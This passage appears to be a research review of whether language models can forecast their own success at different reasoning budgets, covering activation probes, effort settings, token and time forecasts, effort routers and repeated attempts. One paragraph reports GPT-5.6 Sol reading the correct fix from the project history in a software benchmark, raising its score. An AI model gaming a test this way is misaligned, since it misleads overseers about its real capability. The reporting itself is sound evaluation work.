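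But the models gave those ratings after answering, so the result isn't evidence about forecasts. In a smaller test, six models reflected first and then either answered or abstained. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after reflecting on confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. For DeepSeek V3.2, the same three figures were 38.2%, 45.7% and 46.9%. Reflecting on effort instead of confidence raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models and lowered it by 0.8 points for Llama. So the evidence that effort ratings predict success better than confidence ratings when both are made before answering comes mainly from Claude. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also did not vary the thinking budget, so it remains unknown whether the tasks a model rates as high effort are the ones that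 would gain most from more thinking.

### Reading a forecast from the model's activations

A probe can forecast success without the model writing anything. The experimenter runs the model on each question, records its activations just before the first token of the response, and trains a classifier to predict from them whether the response will be correct. The model has produced no reasoning at that point, so the prediction is a forecast even if the model then thinks at length.

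Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two older models that reason step by step only when prompted to. They balanced three sets of maths problems so that the model's reasoning succeeded on half of each, which means guessing would be 50% accurate. The probe predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, while BERT, a text classifier given only the prompt, reached 53.5% to 69.1%. The probe beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points across the six combinations of model and problem set. Much of the probe's success could therefore have come from features visible in the problem's text.

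In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) extended the method to different amounts of thinking. They ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort, with five attempts per problem. For each effort setting and problem set, they trained a separate linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the model's activations. They mainly trained the probes to predict whether the most common of the five answers was correct.

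As effort increased from low to high, accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The probe's AUROC, averaged over three problem sets, fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The model's activations seemed to become less useful for predicting which problems it would still fail.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested probes on problems from the AMC, a competition for American school students. Students' results show how hard each problem is for humans. Probes trained to predict this human difficulty were about equally accurate at every effort level, with a rank correlation of 0.84 at low effort and 0.83 at medium and high. Probes trained to predict the model's own success rate on the same problems became less accurate as effort rose, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.50 and then 0.40. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that humans find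 hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Still, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did at every effort level.

### Why the probe got worse at high effort

About four fifths of the fall in the average from 0.78 to 0.64 comes from one very small test, the 30-problem 2025 AIME. Without it, the average for the other two tests, MATH and GSM8K, falls from 0.81 to 0.77. At high effort the model failed only two AIME problems, which leaves 56 pairs of a success and a failure to rank. The linear probe ranked 21 of them correctly.

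The table gives the results for each problem set, including AMC, which is not part of the average. The last column gives the results for a classifier that saw only the problem text.

| Problem set | Approximate failures at high effort | Linear probe, low → high | Words only, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 400 of 5,000 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| AMC | 485 of 2,975 | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.63 |
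| GSM8K | 74 of 1,319 | 0.77 → 0.68 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 of 30 | 0.73 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.34 |

The probe did not get worse on MATH, where there are plenty of failures to rank, which suggests that extended thinking does not generally erase the signal of success. The fall on AMC is better evidence of a real change, since it is based on hundreds of failures.

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that part of the signal remains but is no longer linear. They also trained a small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe. Its average AUROC was 0.79 at low effort, 0.67 at medium and 0.76 at high, where the linear probe's was 0.64. But the gain at high effort also comes from the two AIME failures, where the network ranked 48 of the 56 pairs correctly. At the same effort, it did worse than the linear probe on both MATH (0.82 against 0.86) and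 GSM8K (0.61 against 0.68). When the target was the model's success rate on AMC problems, the network's correlation fell to 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe. These poor results don't rule out a non-linear signal, because a network needs more training data than a linear probe and the AMC training set had only 640 problems.

The remaining failures may also be mostly chance, which would lower even a perfect forecaster's AUROC, as in the earlier example of two tasks at three budgets. Results from the classifier that used only words support this explanation, because changes in the model's activations can't affect it. Its AUROC still fell on the same problem sets as the probe's and held steady on MATH. On AMC it fell by about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the probe. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the outcomes becoming harder to predict. That doesn't mean the outcomes are random,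 since the failures could depend on details that word counts don't capture.

Noise in the measurements may add to the effect. A success rate measured from five attempts can have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Such noise matters more when most problems have similar, high success rates, because it changes more of the ranking the probe has to match.

Repeated runs could separate these explanations. An experimenter could run each problem 100 times at each effort level and use the success rate in one half of the runs to forecast outcomes in the other half. That forecast would be close to the best possible. If its AUROC fell as effort rose, as the probe's did, chance would explain the fall. If it stayed high, the outcomes would still be predictable, and the experimenter could train non-linear probes on many more problems to look for the missing signal. If those probes failed too, the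 signal would probably be absent from the activations before the first token. It could still appear once the model starts reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced problems by difficulty and found a signal of eventual success within the first few reasoning tokens.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to choose, for each problem, between GPT-OSS-20B at one of its three effort levels and two smaller models. This choice depends on how much a larger budget is predicted to raise the chance of success, as well as on the chance itself. On MATH, choosing with the probes matched the accuracy of high effort, about 92%, and cost roughly 70% less. But using medium effort on every problem would have reached 91.4% for $11.78, compared with 92.1% for $12.56 with the probes. Most of the saving therefore came from avoiding high effort, which a user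 could do without any forecast. Choosing with perfect knowledge of which option would succeed would have reached 95.7% for $6.44.

### Forecasts at several budgets

It appears that no one has published an experiment in which one model estimates its probability of success on the same task at several named budgets. Researchers have predicted success curves without asking the model, and those predictions are a baseline that a model's own forecasts would have to beat.

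Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat each response as a race between finishing correctly and finishing incorrectly, with the token budget as the time limit. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens, and a third reached the 4,096-token cap without finishing.

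Let h₁(t) be the rate at which responses still unfinished after t tokens finish correctly, and h₂(t) the rate at which they finish incorrectly. The share still unfinished after t tokens is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du),

and the probability of a correct answer within a budget B is

F(B) = ∫₀ᴮ h₁(t) S(t) dt.

If the rates are constant, at 0.3 correct and 0.1 incorrect finishes per 1,000 tokens, the chance of success is 25% with 1,000 tokens and 60% with 4,000. It cannot exceed 75%, because a quarter of responses eventually finish with a wrong answer.

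Jiang and colleagues estimated these rates for ten model configurations from the text of MATH problems, without using the models' activations or asking the models anything. They used these predictions to choose a configuration and a token budget for each problem. Compared with a strong reference method, this cut the average cost by 53% at hypothetical prices and lowered the share of problems answered correctly from 97.3% to 96.4%. Success at different budgets can therefore be predicted to some extent without any self-knowledge on the model's part.

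*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) starts from a simpler curve that applies the pass@k formula to fixed blocks of tokens instead of separate attempts. The paper argues that this curve can be badly calibrated, because an unfinished attempt may already contain a good strategy and need only more tokens to carry it out. It therefore models finding a strategy separately from completing the proof. A model forecasting its own success would likewise need to predict both whether it can find an approach and how long that approach would take to write out.

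*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asked models about their own future reasoning, but not about their chance of success. Its prompt describes an ethical dilemma, tells the model it will later reason through the dilemma step by step, and asks it to predict the probability it will then give each action. A similar prompt could ask a model for its chance of solving a maths problem with 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 thinking tokens.

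The experiment would need some tasks that the model solves almost immediately, some that it solves only with a large budget, and some that it never solves. The model would make each forecast with thinking off and the budget stated in the prompt. It should forecast each budget in a separate conversation, because a model that sees all four budgets could simply write four rising numbers. A second version could allow a few hundred thinking tokens for the forecast and leave out any task that the model can solve with that many. Comparing the two versions would show how much the lack of thinking harms the forecast.

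Measuring the true gain on each task takes many attempts. The standard error of the measured gain on one task can reach 16 percentage points with 20 attempts at each budget, and 7 points with 100. Grouping tasks by their predicted gain would reduce the number of attempts needed per task. If the model predicts a gain of about 30 points on 50 tasks, the average measured gain on those tasks has a standard error of at most about 2 points, even with 20 attempts per budget.

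If the model predicted the same gain on every task, its predictions would reflect only the general fact that thinking helps. To show knowledge of its own abilities, it would have to predict which tasks gain most, and do so more accurately than a method like that of Jiang and colleagues. It would also have to predict this more accurately than a different model that had seen the same tasks and the first model's average success rate at each budget.

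## Predicting how much thinking a task needs

A user choosing an effort setting and a model deciding how long to work both have to guess how much thinking a task needs. Few budgets guarantee success, so this need has to be defined in terms of a probability of success. A convenient measure is the budget that gives the model a 50% chance, which is the midpoint if the success curve is S-shaped. A mistake about the midpoint matters most when the available budget is close to it, which is when the task lies on the capability boundary.

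### Misjudging the midpoint

Suppose the chance of success is a logistic function of the number of doublings of the budget. With a budget of B tokens and a midpoint of M tokens, it is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 · log₂(B/M))).

The number 1.5 sets how steeply the curve rises. In this example, the true midpoint is 8,000 tokens. The table shows the forecasts of someone who knows the curve's shape but estimates the midpoint at half or twice its true value.

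| Budget | True chance | Forecast with midpoint at 4,000 | Forecast with midpoint at 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| 64,000 tokens | 98.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% |

Either mistake moves the forecast by 32 percentage points at 8,000 tokens, but by less than 4 points at 64,000. A small error in the midpoint shifts the forecast by about 1.5 · P(1 − P) per doubling, which is largest when P is 50%. P(1 − P) is also the variance of a single outcome, so forecasts are most sensitive to this mistake on tasks where a single run provides the least evidence about whether the forecast was right.

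A model can misplace the midpoint and still correctly predict the gain from thinking longer. In this case, doubling the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens adds 32 points. A model that overestimates the need and puts the midpoint at 16,000 underestimates its chance of success at 8,000, but it still predicts a 32-point gain, from 18% to 50%, because the curve is symmetrical. If it underestimates the need and puts the midpoint at 4,000, it predicts a gain of only 13.5 points, less than half the actual gain.

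### Forecasts of tokens and running time

Researchers have more often asked agents to predict how many tokens they will use on a task than how many they need. The two can differ widely, because an agent may solve a task early and use most of its tokens on checking, or use millions of tokens on a task it never solves.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models forecast their own token use on 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. Before each forecast, the agent could explore the code and run commands, but it had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens, where predictions stayed within a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions.

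Input is easy to underestimate because an agent typically re-reads the whole conversation each time it acts. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 50 calls to the model adds 2,000 more. The conversation grows to about 110,000 tokens, but the total input is about 2.95 million. An agent that left out the re-reading would underestimate its input by a factor of about 27, even if it predicted every step correctly.

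Some of the error is unavoidable because costs vary between runs. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and runs on one task could differ by up to 30 times. Making the forecast also added more than twice the cost of the task itself for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% of the task's cost for GPT-5.2.

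A separate forecasting program has little advantage over the agent's own forecast before the work starts. On tasks from the same benchmark, the program in *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) had an average error of 144,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, compared with 152,000 for the agent's forecast. Most of the program's advantage came later, from evidence gathered during the run.

Forecasts of running time err in the opposite direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would take on each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to software projects and automated research. They then timed the agents on the same tasks in separate runs without a time limit.

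| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical miss, in either direction | Average ratio of forecast to running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 1.3 |

The agents could tell long tasks from short ones. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol and Fable 5.1 forecast that it would take about eight times as long on average, and Astra about 13 times. Sol's forecasts were generally too high, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. A similar correction would do little for Fable 5.1, whose forecasts were nearly right on average but often much too high or much too low.

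The results for tokens and time are compatible, since they cover different models, tasks and quantities. Running time also depends on the speed of the hardware, which a model can't observe directly. Earlier models overestimated time even more. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's median estimate on 68 tasks was about six times the true duration.

Even an accurate forecast of running time would be little help in predicting whether extra time improves the result. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for set periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same for the longest and shortest periods on nearly two thirds of tasks and rose on only about a quarter. Fable 5.1's results are weak evidence about the value of time, because it worked only 1.9 times as long when asked to work 16 times as long. Astra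 worked about 12 times as long, but its score still rose on only 23% of tasks.

### The value of one more step

To decide whether more thinking is worthwhile, a model has to compare its likely benefit with its cost. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991 as the value of computation. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives a one-step version:

value of one more step = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ.

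Here sₜ is the state of the work after t steps, V(sₜ) is the expected value of stopping there with the best answer available, and κ is the penalty for taking another step. E[…] is an average over what the next step might produce, since the model has to decide before taking it. Another step is worth taking when the formula gives a positive value.

Looking only one step ahead can be misleading. Suppose a solved task is worth $1, every 1,000 tokens cost 5 cents, and the success curve is the one above with its midpoint at 8,000 tokens. If the model uses its whole allowance, raising the allowance from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 3.6 cents but costs 5. Raising it from 1,000 to 8,000 adds 49 points for 35 cents, a net gain of about 14 cents. At 64,000 tokens, another 8,000 cost 40 cents and add only a quarter of a point.

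The formula also shows why difficulty is a poor guide to how long a model should think. A hard task may have a promising next step, or it may be hopeless, in which case the model should stop. A rule of thinking longer about harder tasks would have the model keep thinking in both cases.

The cost of a task can include the user's waiting time as well as the price of tokens. Sun and colleagues valued this time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and estimated that it made up 58% to 98% of the total cost of agentic tasks. This assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting. If the user leaves the agent to work overnight, waiting adds almost nothing to the cost, and much more thinking may be worthwhile.

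### Tasks gained and lost at higher effort

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published a task-by-task comparison of effort settings. They tested eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on four benchmarks. At each effort level, every model made:

- ten attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME;
- four attempts at each of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond;
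- one attempt at each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1;
- one attempt at each of 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

Higher effort usually raised the average score. On AIME, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. But models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When the open model Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 21 new questions but lost five it had solved before, a net gain of 16. A question counted as solved if any of the four attempts was right. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks but lost eight when it went from high to xhigh, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest.

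A task can be lost by chance, even if more thinking didn't make the model worse at it. If a task has a 50% chance of success at both settings and is run once at each, it will look lost 25% of the time. Even if higher effort raises the chance from 50% to 70%, the task will look lost 15% of the time. Sol's eight losses and five gains are weak evidence that higher effort hurt its performance. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time.

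To check the effect of chance, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, another software benchmark, which included four runs of each task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Each of the five models available still lost at least one task at every increase in effort. But a task with a 20% chance of success at both levels would meet this stricter test 24% of the time, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance. The results show that a user can't rely on higher effort to solve every task that lower effort solved, but they don't show that higher effort lowered the chance of success on any particular task.

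Some of the apparent gains from effort also came from finding the correct fix in the test environment. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contains each software project's history, which can include that fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels, though a test with only 44 tasks could have missed a real gain of several points. A model could therefore have correctly forecast that effort would help on the original tasks even if the extra effort only made it more likely to find the fix.

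Higher effort also raised costs on tasks that models could solve with less. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Much of the extra work was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Turning reasoning off could also cost more than using low effort. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls on average with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so no reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

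### Choosing an effort level for each task

If the best effort level varies from task to task, a model might save money by choosing it in advance. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving each model a description of the task and a list of effort levels, and asking for the lowest level at which it believed it could solve the task. They warned the model in the prompt that more thinking costs money and takes time but often determines whether a hard task gets solved. The model had to answer in one line without attempting the task. It made the choice at low effort (high for GLM-5.2, which has no low setting), so it could do some hidden thinking before answering.

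Letting models choose their own effort level had no consistent advantage over choosing one at random. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% with either method, and letting it choose cost only 3.1% less. This is the most direct test of whether current models can predict how much effort a task needs, and they did poorly. But the prompt described the levels only in phrases such as "moderate thinking", without token counts, prices or past success rates. A model could have judged the task well without knowing how much reasoning it would do at "medium".

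Sun and colleagues also calculated the results of an oracle, which picks the lowest effort level that succeeded on each task, or the lowest level available if none did. The oracle is an unfair standard for a forecaster because it also benefits from luck. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of success at each of five levels, whatever the effort. With one run per level, the oracle finds a success 97% of the time, while choosing a level in advance succeeds only 50% of the time. The gap between self-chosen effort and the oracle therefore overstates the possible gain from better forecasting.

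The most practical alternative needed no forecast. It starts at the lowest effort and tries again at the highest if an external check, such as a set of tests, shows that the first attempt failed. Let the low-effort attempt cost c_L and succeed with probability p_L, and let the high-effort attempt cost c_H. The expected cost is

c_L + (1 − p_L) c_H,

which is less than c_H whenever p_L is greater than c_L/c_H. If low effort costs a quarter as much as high effort, for example, starting low saves money as long as it succeeds more than 25% of the time. The real threshold is often higher, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to be more expensive at high effort too.

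Compared with always using the highest effort, this method cut the median cost across models by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it lowered the cost for four models and raised it for the other four, from a 30.5% decrease for Kimi K3 to an 88.3% increase for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its success rate was at least as high as that of the highest effort for every model on every benchmark, but the calculation guarantees this because it combines the recorded successes from both levels, which gives each task a second chance.

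The DeepSWE results allow a fairer comparison, in which every method gets a second attempt after a failure. The table shows success rates and average costs per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
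| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

"High" means xhigh for the first four models. For GLM-5.2, "low" means high and "high" means max. Two attempts at the higher level always solved the most tasks, so the reason to start low is to save money, not to avoid harm from thinking too much. Starting low also depends on a reliable check for failure. Without one, the model would have to report its own failures, and the savings would depend on how accurate those reports were.

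### Foresight or a difficulty rule

A model can learn to think longer about problems that look harder, and this often works because those problems tend to need more thinking. To show foresight, a model would have to choose its thinking time well where this rule fails, such as on a problem that looks hard but that it can solve quickly, or one that it will fail however long it thinks.

Garikaparthi tested some cases where the rule fails, using running time instead of tokens. In 11 pairs of tasks, the task labelled harder ran faster. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two of the 11 pairs, fewer than expected from guessing, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty. Difficulty may also explain part of the correlation in Bai and colleagues' token forecasts, since human ratings of how long a task would take had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the tokens agents used.

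Training can make a model much better at allocating its thinking, though the improvement may not come from predicting how much a task needs. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer three maths problems in order within a shared budget of 1,024 tokens. Before each solution, the model had to state whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. It could also skip the problem. The first stage of training used the model's own correct solutions, labelled with their actual lengths, and taught it to skip problems it had repeatedly failed. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded an answer only if it was correct and its length fell within the stated range.

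After training, the stated level matched the actual one 87% to 92% of the time. But the model could have achieved this either by predicting how long its solution would be or by stating a level and then writing a solution of that length. Both would earn the same reward, and the first stage also taught the model to follow each label with a solution of matching length. An experimenter could test this by replacing the stated level with a different one. If the solution's length changed to match, the statement would be at least partly a plan rather than a prediction. The match rate also depends on how evenly the solutions are spread over the levels, since always naming the most common level would score well if most solutions were short.

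Comparing results with and without the stated levels gives mixed evidence on whether they help. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of three when harder problems are either mixed in or placed towards the start.

| Version of the model | 1,024 tokens, mixed order | 1,024 tokens, hard first | 512 tokens, mixed order | 512 tokens, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
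| Trained with stated levels | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Trained without them | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

When the model stated levels, it did slightly worse at the budget used in training but clearly better at half that budget. Stating levels may help the model keep its solutions short when tokens are scarce, which is useful whether or not the model accurately predicts how much thinking each problem needs.

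In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a separate small model, called a router, to choose low, medium or high effort before each step of an agent's work. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B. To create training examples, they took successful runs at high effort and repeated each step three times at every level. They labelled each step with the lowest level that reliably reproduced the original action. The table compares the router with other ways of choosing effort on TAU-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, and WebArena, which tests agents on websites. It gives success rates and the total reasoning tokens for the whole test.

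| How the effort was chosen | TAU-Bench retail | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 35.0%, 25,000 | 37.4%, 67,000 |
| Always medium | 47.3%, 137,000 | 42.6%, 538,000 |
| Always high | 54.8%, 1,007,000 | 45.0%, 2,763,000 |
| At random | 43.5%, 359,000 | 40.3%, 857,000 |
| By GPT-5, with a prompt | 40.0%, 132,000 | 41.1%, 1,159,000 |
| By Gemini 3 Pro, with a prompt | 46.1%, 128,000 | 41.9%, 1,164,000 |
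| By the trained router | 54.8%, 652,000 | 46.5%, 1,512,000 |

The router did as well as high effort while using 35% to 45% fewer reasoning tokens. Both tests have just over a hundred tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the effort level, they did no better than medium effort throughout, and on WebArena they used twice as many tokens. They were choosing for a different model, so their results don't measure how well a model can predict its own need for thinking.

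Reinforcement learning improved the router further on the retail tasks, to 58.5% with 476,000 tokens. On TAU-Bench's airline tasks the router reached 42.0%, but always using medium effort did equally well with fewer tokens. The router learned from records of what the agent could do at each effort level. This knowledge is more specific than a general difficulty rule, but it is in the router, not the agent. The router also bases each choice on the work so far, so it isn't forecasting the whole task in advance. Yang, Hou and colleagues excluded tasks that the agent never solved from the reinforcement learning, so this stage didn't train the router to recognise when further effort is hopeless.

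Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, tested whether methods for choosing between thinking and not thinking can work before a model starts reasoning. They used three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on maths and science questions. To turn thinking off, they supplied an empty or ready-made thinking section so the model would go straight to its answer. Some methods relied on the model's stated judgement or confidence level, while others used internal signals such as its uncertainty over the words of a trial answer.

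Asking the model often worked badly. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% with thinking and 19.2% without. One method based on asking for its confidence turned thinking off for 54.5% of questions and scored 29.3%, compared with about 32% expected from turning it off at random for the same share. A method based on the model's uncertainty turned thinking off for 26.8% of questions and scored 48.0%, compared with about 40% expected from turning it off at random for that share. But Tan and colleagues picked the cut-off for the uncertainty method after seeing the results, so its advantage is probably overstated.

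The internal signals were also unreliable across models and problem sets, and their advantage over random choice shrank as the models got larger. In the largest model, turning thinking off did not consistently save tokens. On AIME, it generated 13,933 tokens with thinking off and 11,155 with thinking on, possibly because it started reasoning again in its visible answer.

Even if a model's uncertainty about an immediate answer reliably signals that it may fail without thinking, that uncertainty doesn't show whether thinking would help. To predict the benefit, the model would have to distinguish questions it can solve with more thinking from those it would get wrong anyway. None of these experiments shows a model doing so before it starts work. The trained methods show that useful rules for allocating thinking can be learned, and these may be enough to save money.

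### Time spent on attempts that fail

Reasoning models tend to spend longest on attempts that fail. Wang compared six open reasoning models with humans, using published data from three kinds of reasoning task. The largest comparison used 400 visual puzzles from H-ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a coloured grid. The models responded to difficulty somewhat as humans did, tending to reason longer on puzzles that took humans longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

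Wang found the difference by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Humans' successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones, after allowing for each model's usual length. Some of the people who failed seem to have given up. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful attempts of similar length.

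The data contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that failed it. It doesn't show that a given model thinks longer in its own failed runs. The pattern was less clear on a set of relational reasoning problems, where each model made only five to eight errors. When Wang analysed humans and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both, but a joint analysis found a difference like the one on H-ARC.

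Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern across software tasks. The eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The increase was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The failed tasks were harder, which explains part of the increase. By contrast, Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote less once puzzles became too hard.

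A model's failed attempts can be longer than its successful ones even if each decision to keep thinking was reasonable, because an attempt can stop once it finds a convincing answer and otherwise continues. People may also stop early because they value their time, not because they are better at predicting failure. To measure whether the extra thinking is worthwhile, Wang proposes running the same model on the same puzzle many times with randomly assigned token budgets. If the success rate keeps rising with the budget, the extra successes may justify the long failures. If it levels off while the reasoning keeps getting longer, the extra tokens aren't bringing the model closer to an answer.

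## Repeated attempts

When a model fails a task, its user can have it start again instead of making it think for longer. Each new attempt is another chance of a correct answer, but extra attempts are worthwhile only if the model can solve the task at all and someone can recognise a correct answer. A forecast of success on a single attempt doesn't cover either condition.

### Choosing among the attempts

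Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It is the upper limit on the success rate of any method that picks one of those attempts. A user can reach this limit only with a perfect check, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer, so it doesn't require checking whether any answer is correct. On a yes/no question that each attempt gets right 60% of the time, a vote of 11 attempts is right 75% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 25% of the time, even though at least one of the 11 attempts is almost certainly correct. Adding attempts therefore makes the vote more accurate only when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other, and makes it less accurate when a wrong answer is the most common. The probes of Lugoloobi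 and colleagues mainly forecast the result of a vote among five answers, which is different from success in one attempt.

An imperfect checker also limits the gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Wrong answers are nine times as common, so an accepted answer is right only half the time. If the model stops at the first accepted answer, it succeeds 43% of the time within ten attempts, compared with a pass@10 of 65%, and more attempts can't raise its success rate above 50%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for tasks with several steps: more retries make it more likely that some answer passes the check, but they don't make the accepted answers more accurate.

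Reducing several attempts to one final answer can lose almost all the gain from making them. Cao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 803 visual reasoning problems. It solved 36.1% in one attempt, and at least one of four attempts was correct on 47.3%. Accuracy was 34.0% when a separate model trained to score answers chose among the four, and 36.5% when a language model read all four and gave a final answer.

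A correct attempt may also be a lucky guess. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A small Qwen model got every problem right at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each. Guessing at random among 30 answers would give a pass@100 of 97%. A model that forecast a high pass@100 on these problems would be right, but its user wouldn't know which answer was correct.

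### The same confidence with different gains

Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks in one attempt. The table shows three sets of tasks with this average success rate, assuming independent attempts and a perfect check.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 20% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
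| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model that forecast a 10% chance of success for every task would be perfectly calibrated for one attempt on all three sets. But nine more attempts would raise the chance of success by 55 percentage points on the first set, 35 on the second and zero on the third.

A forecast for a single task has the same ambiguity. A forecast of 10% could mean that the model will fail nine attempts out of ten, or that there is a 50% chance it can't solve the task at all and a 20% chance of success per attempt if it can.

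Real tests contain both kinds of set. Liu and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems in base 7, with 50 problems of each type and 32 attempts at each problem. On three-digit addition, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8% of the problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32. On six-digit multiplication, a 14-billion-parameter version solved 14% at the first attempt and 84% within 32. If all problems of a type had been equally hard, 32 attempts should have solved about 93% of the additions and 99% of the multiplications. The additions look like the first row of the table, while some of the multiplications were probably much harder for the model than others. The first-attempt rates are rough because they come from only four and seven solved problems.

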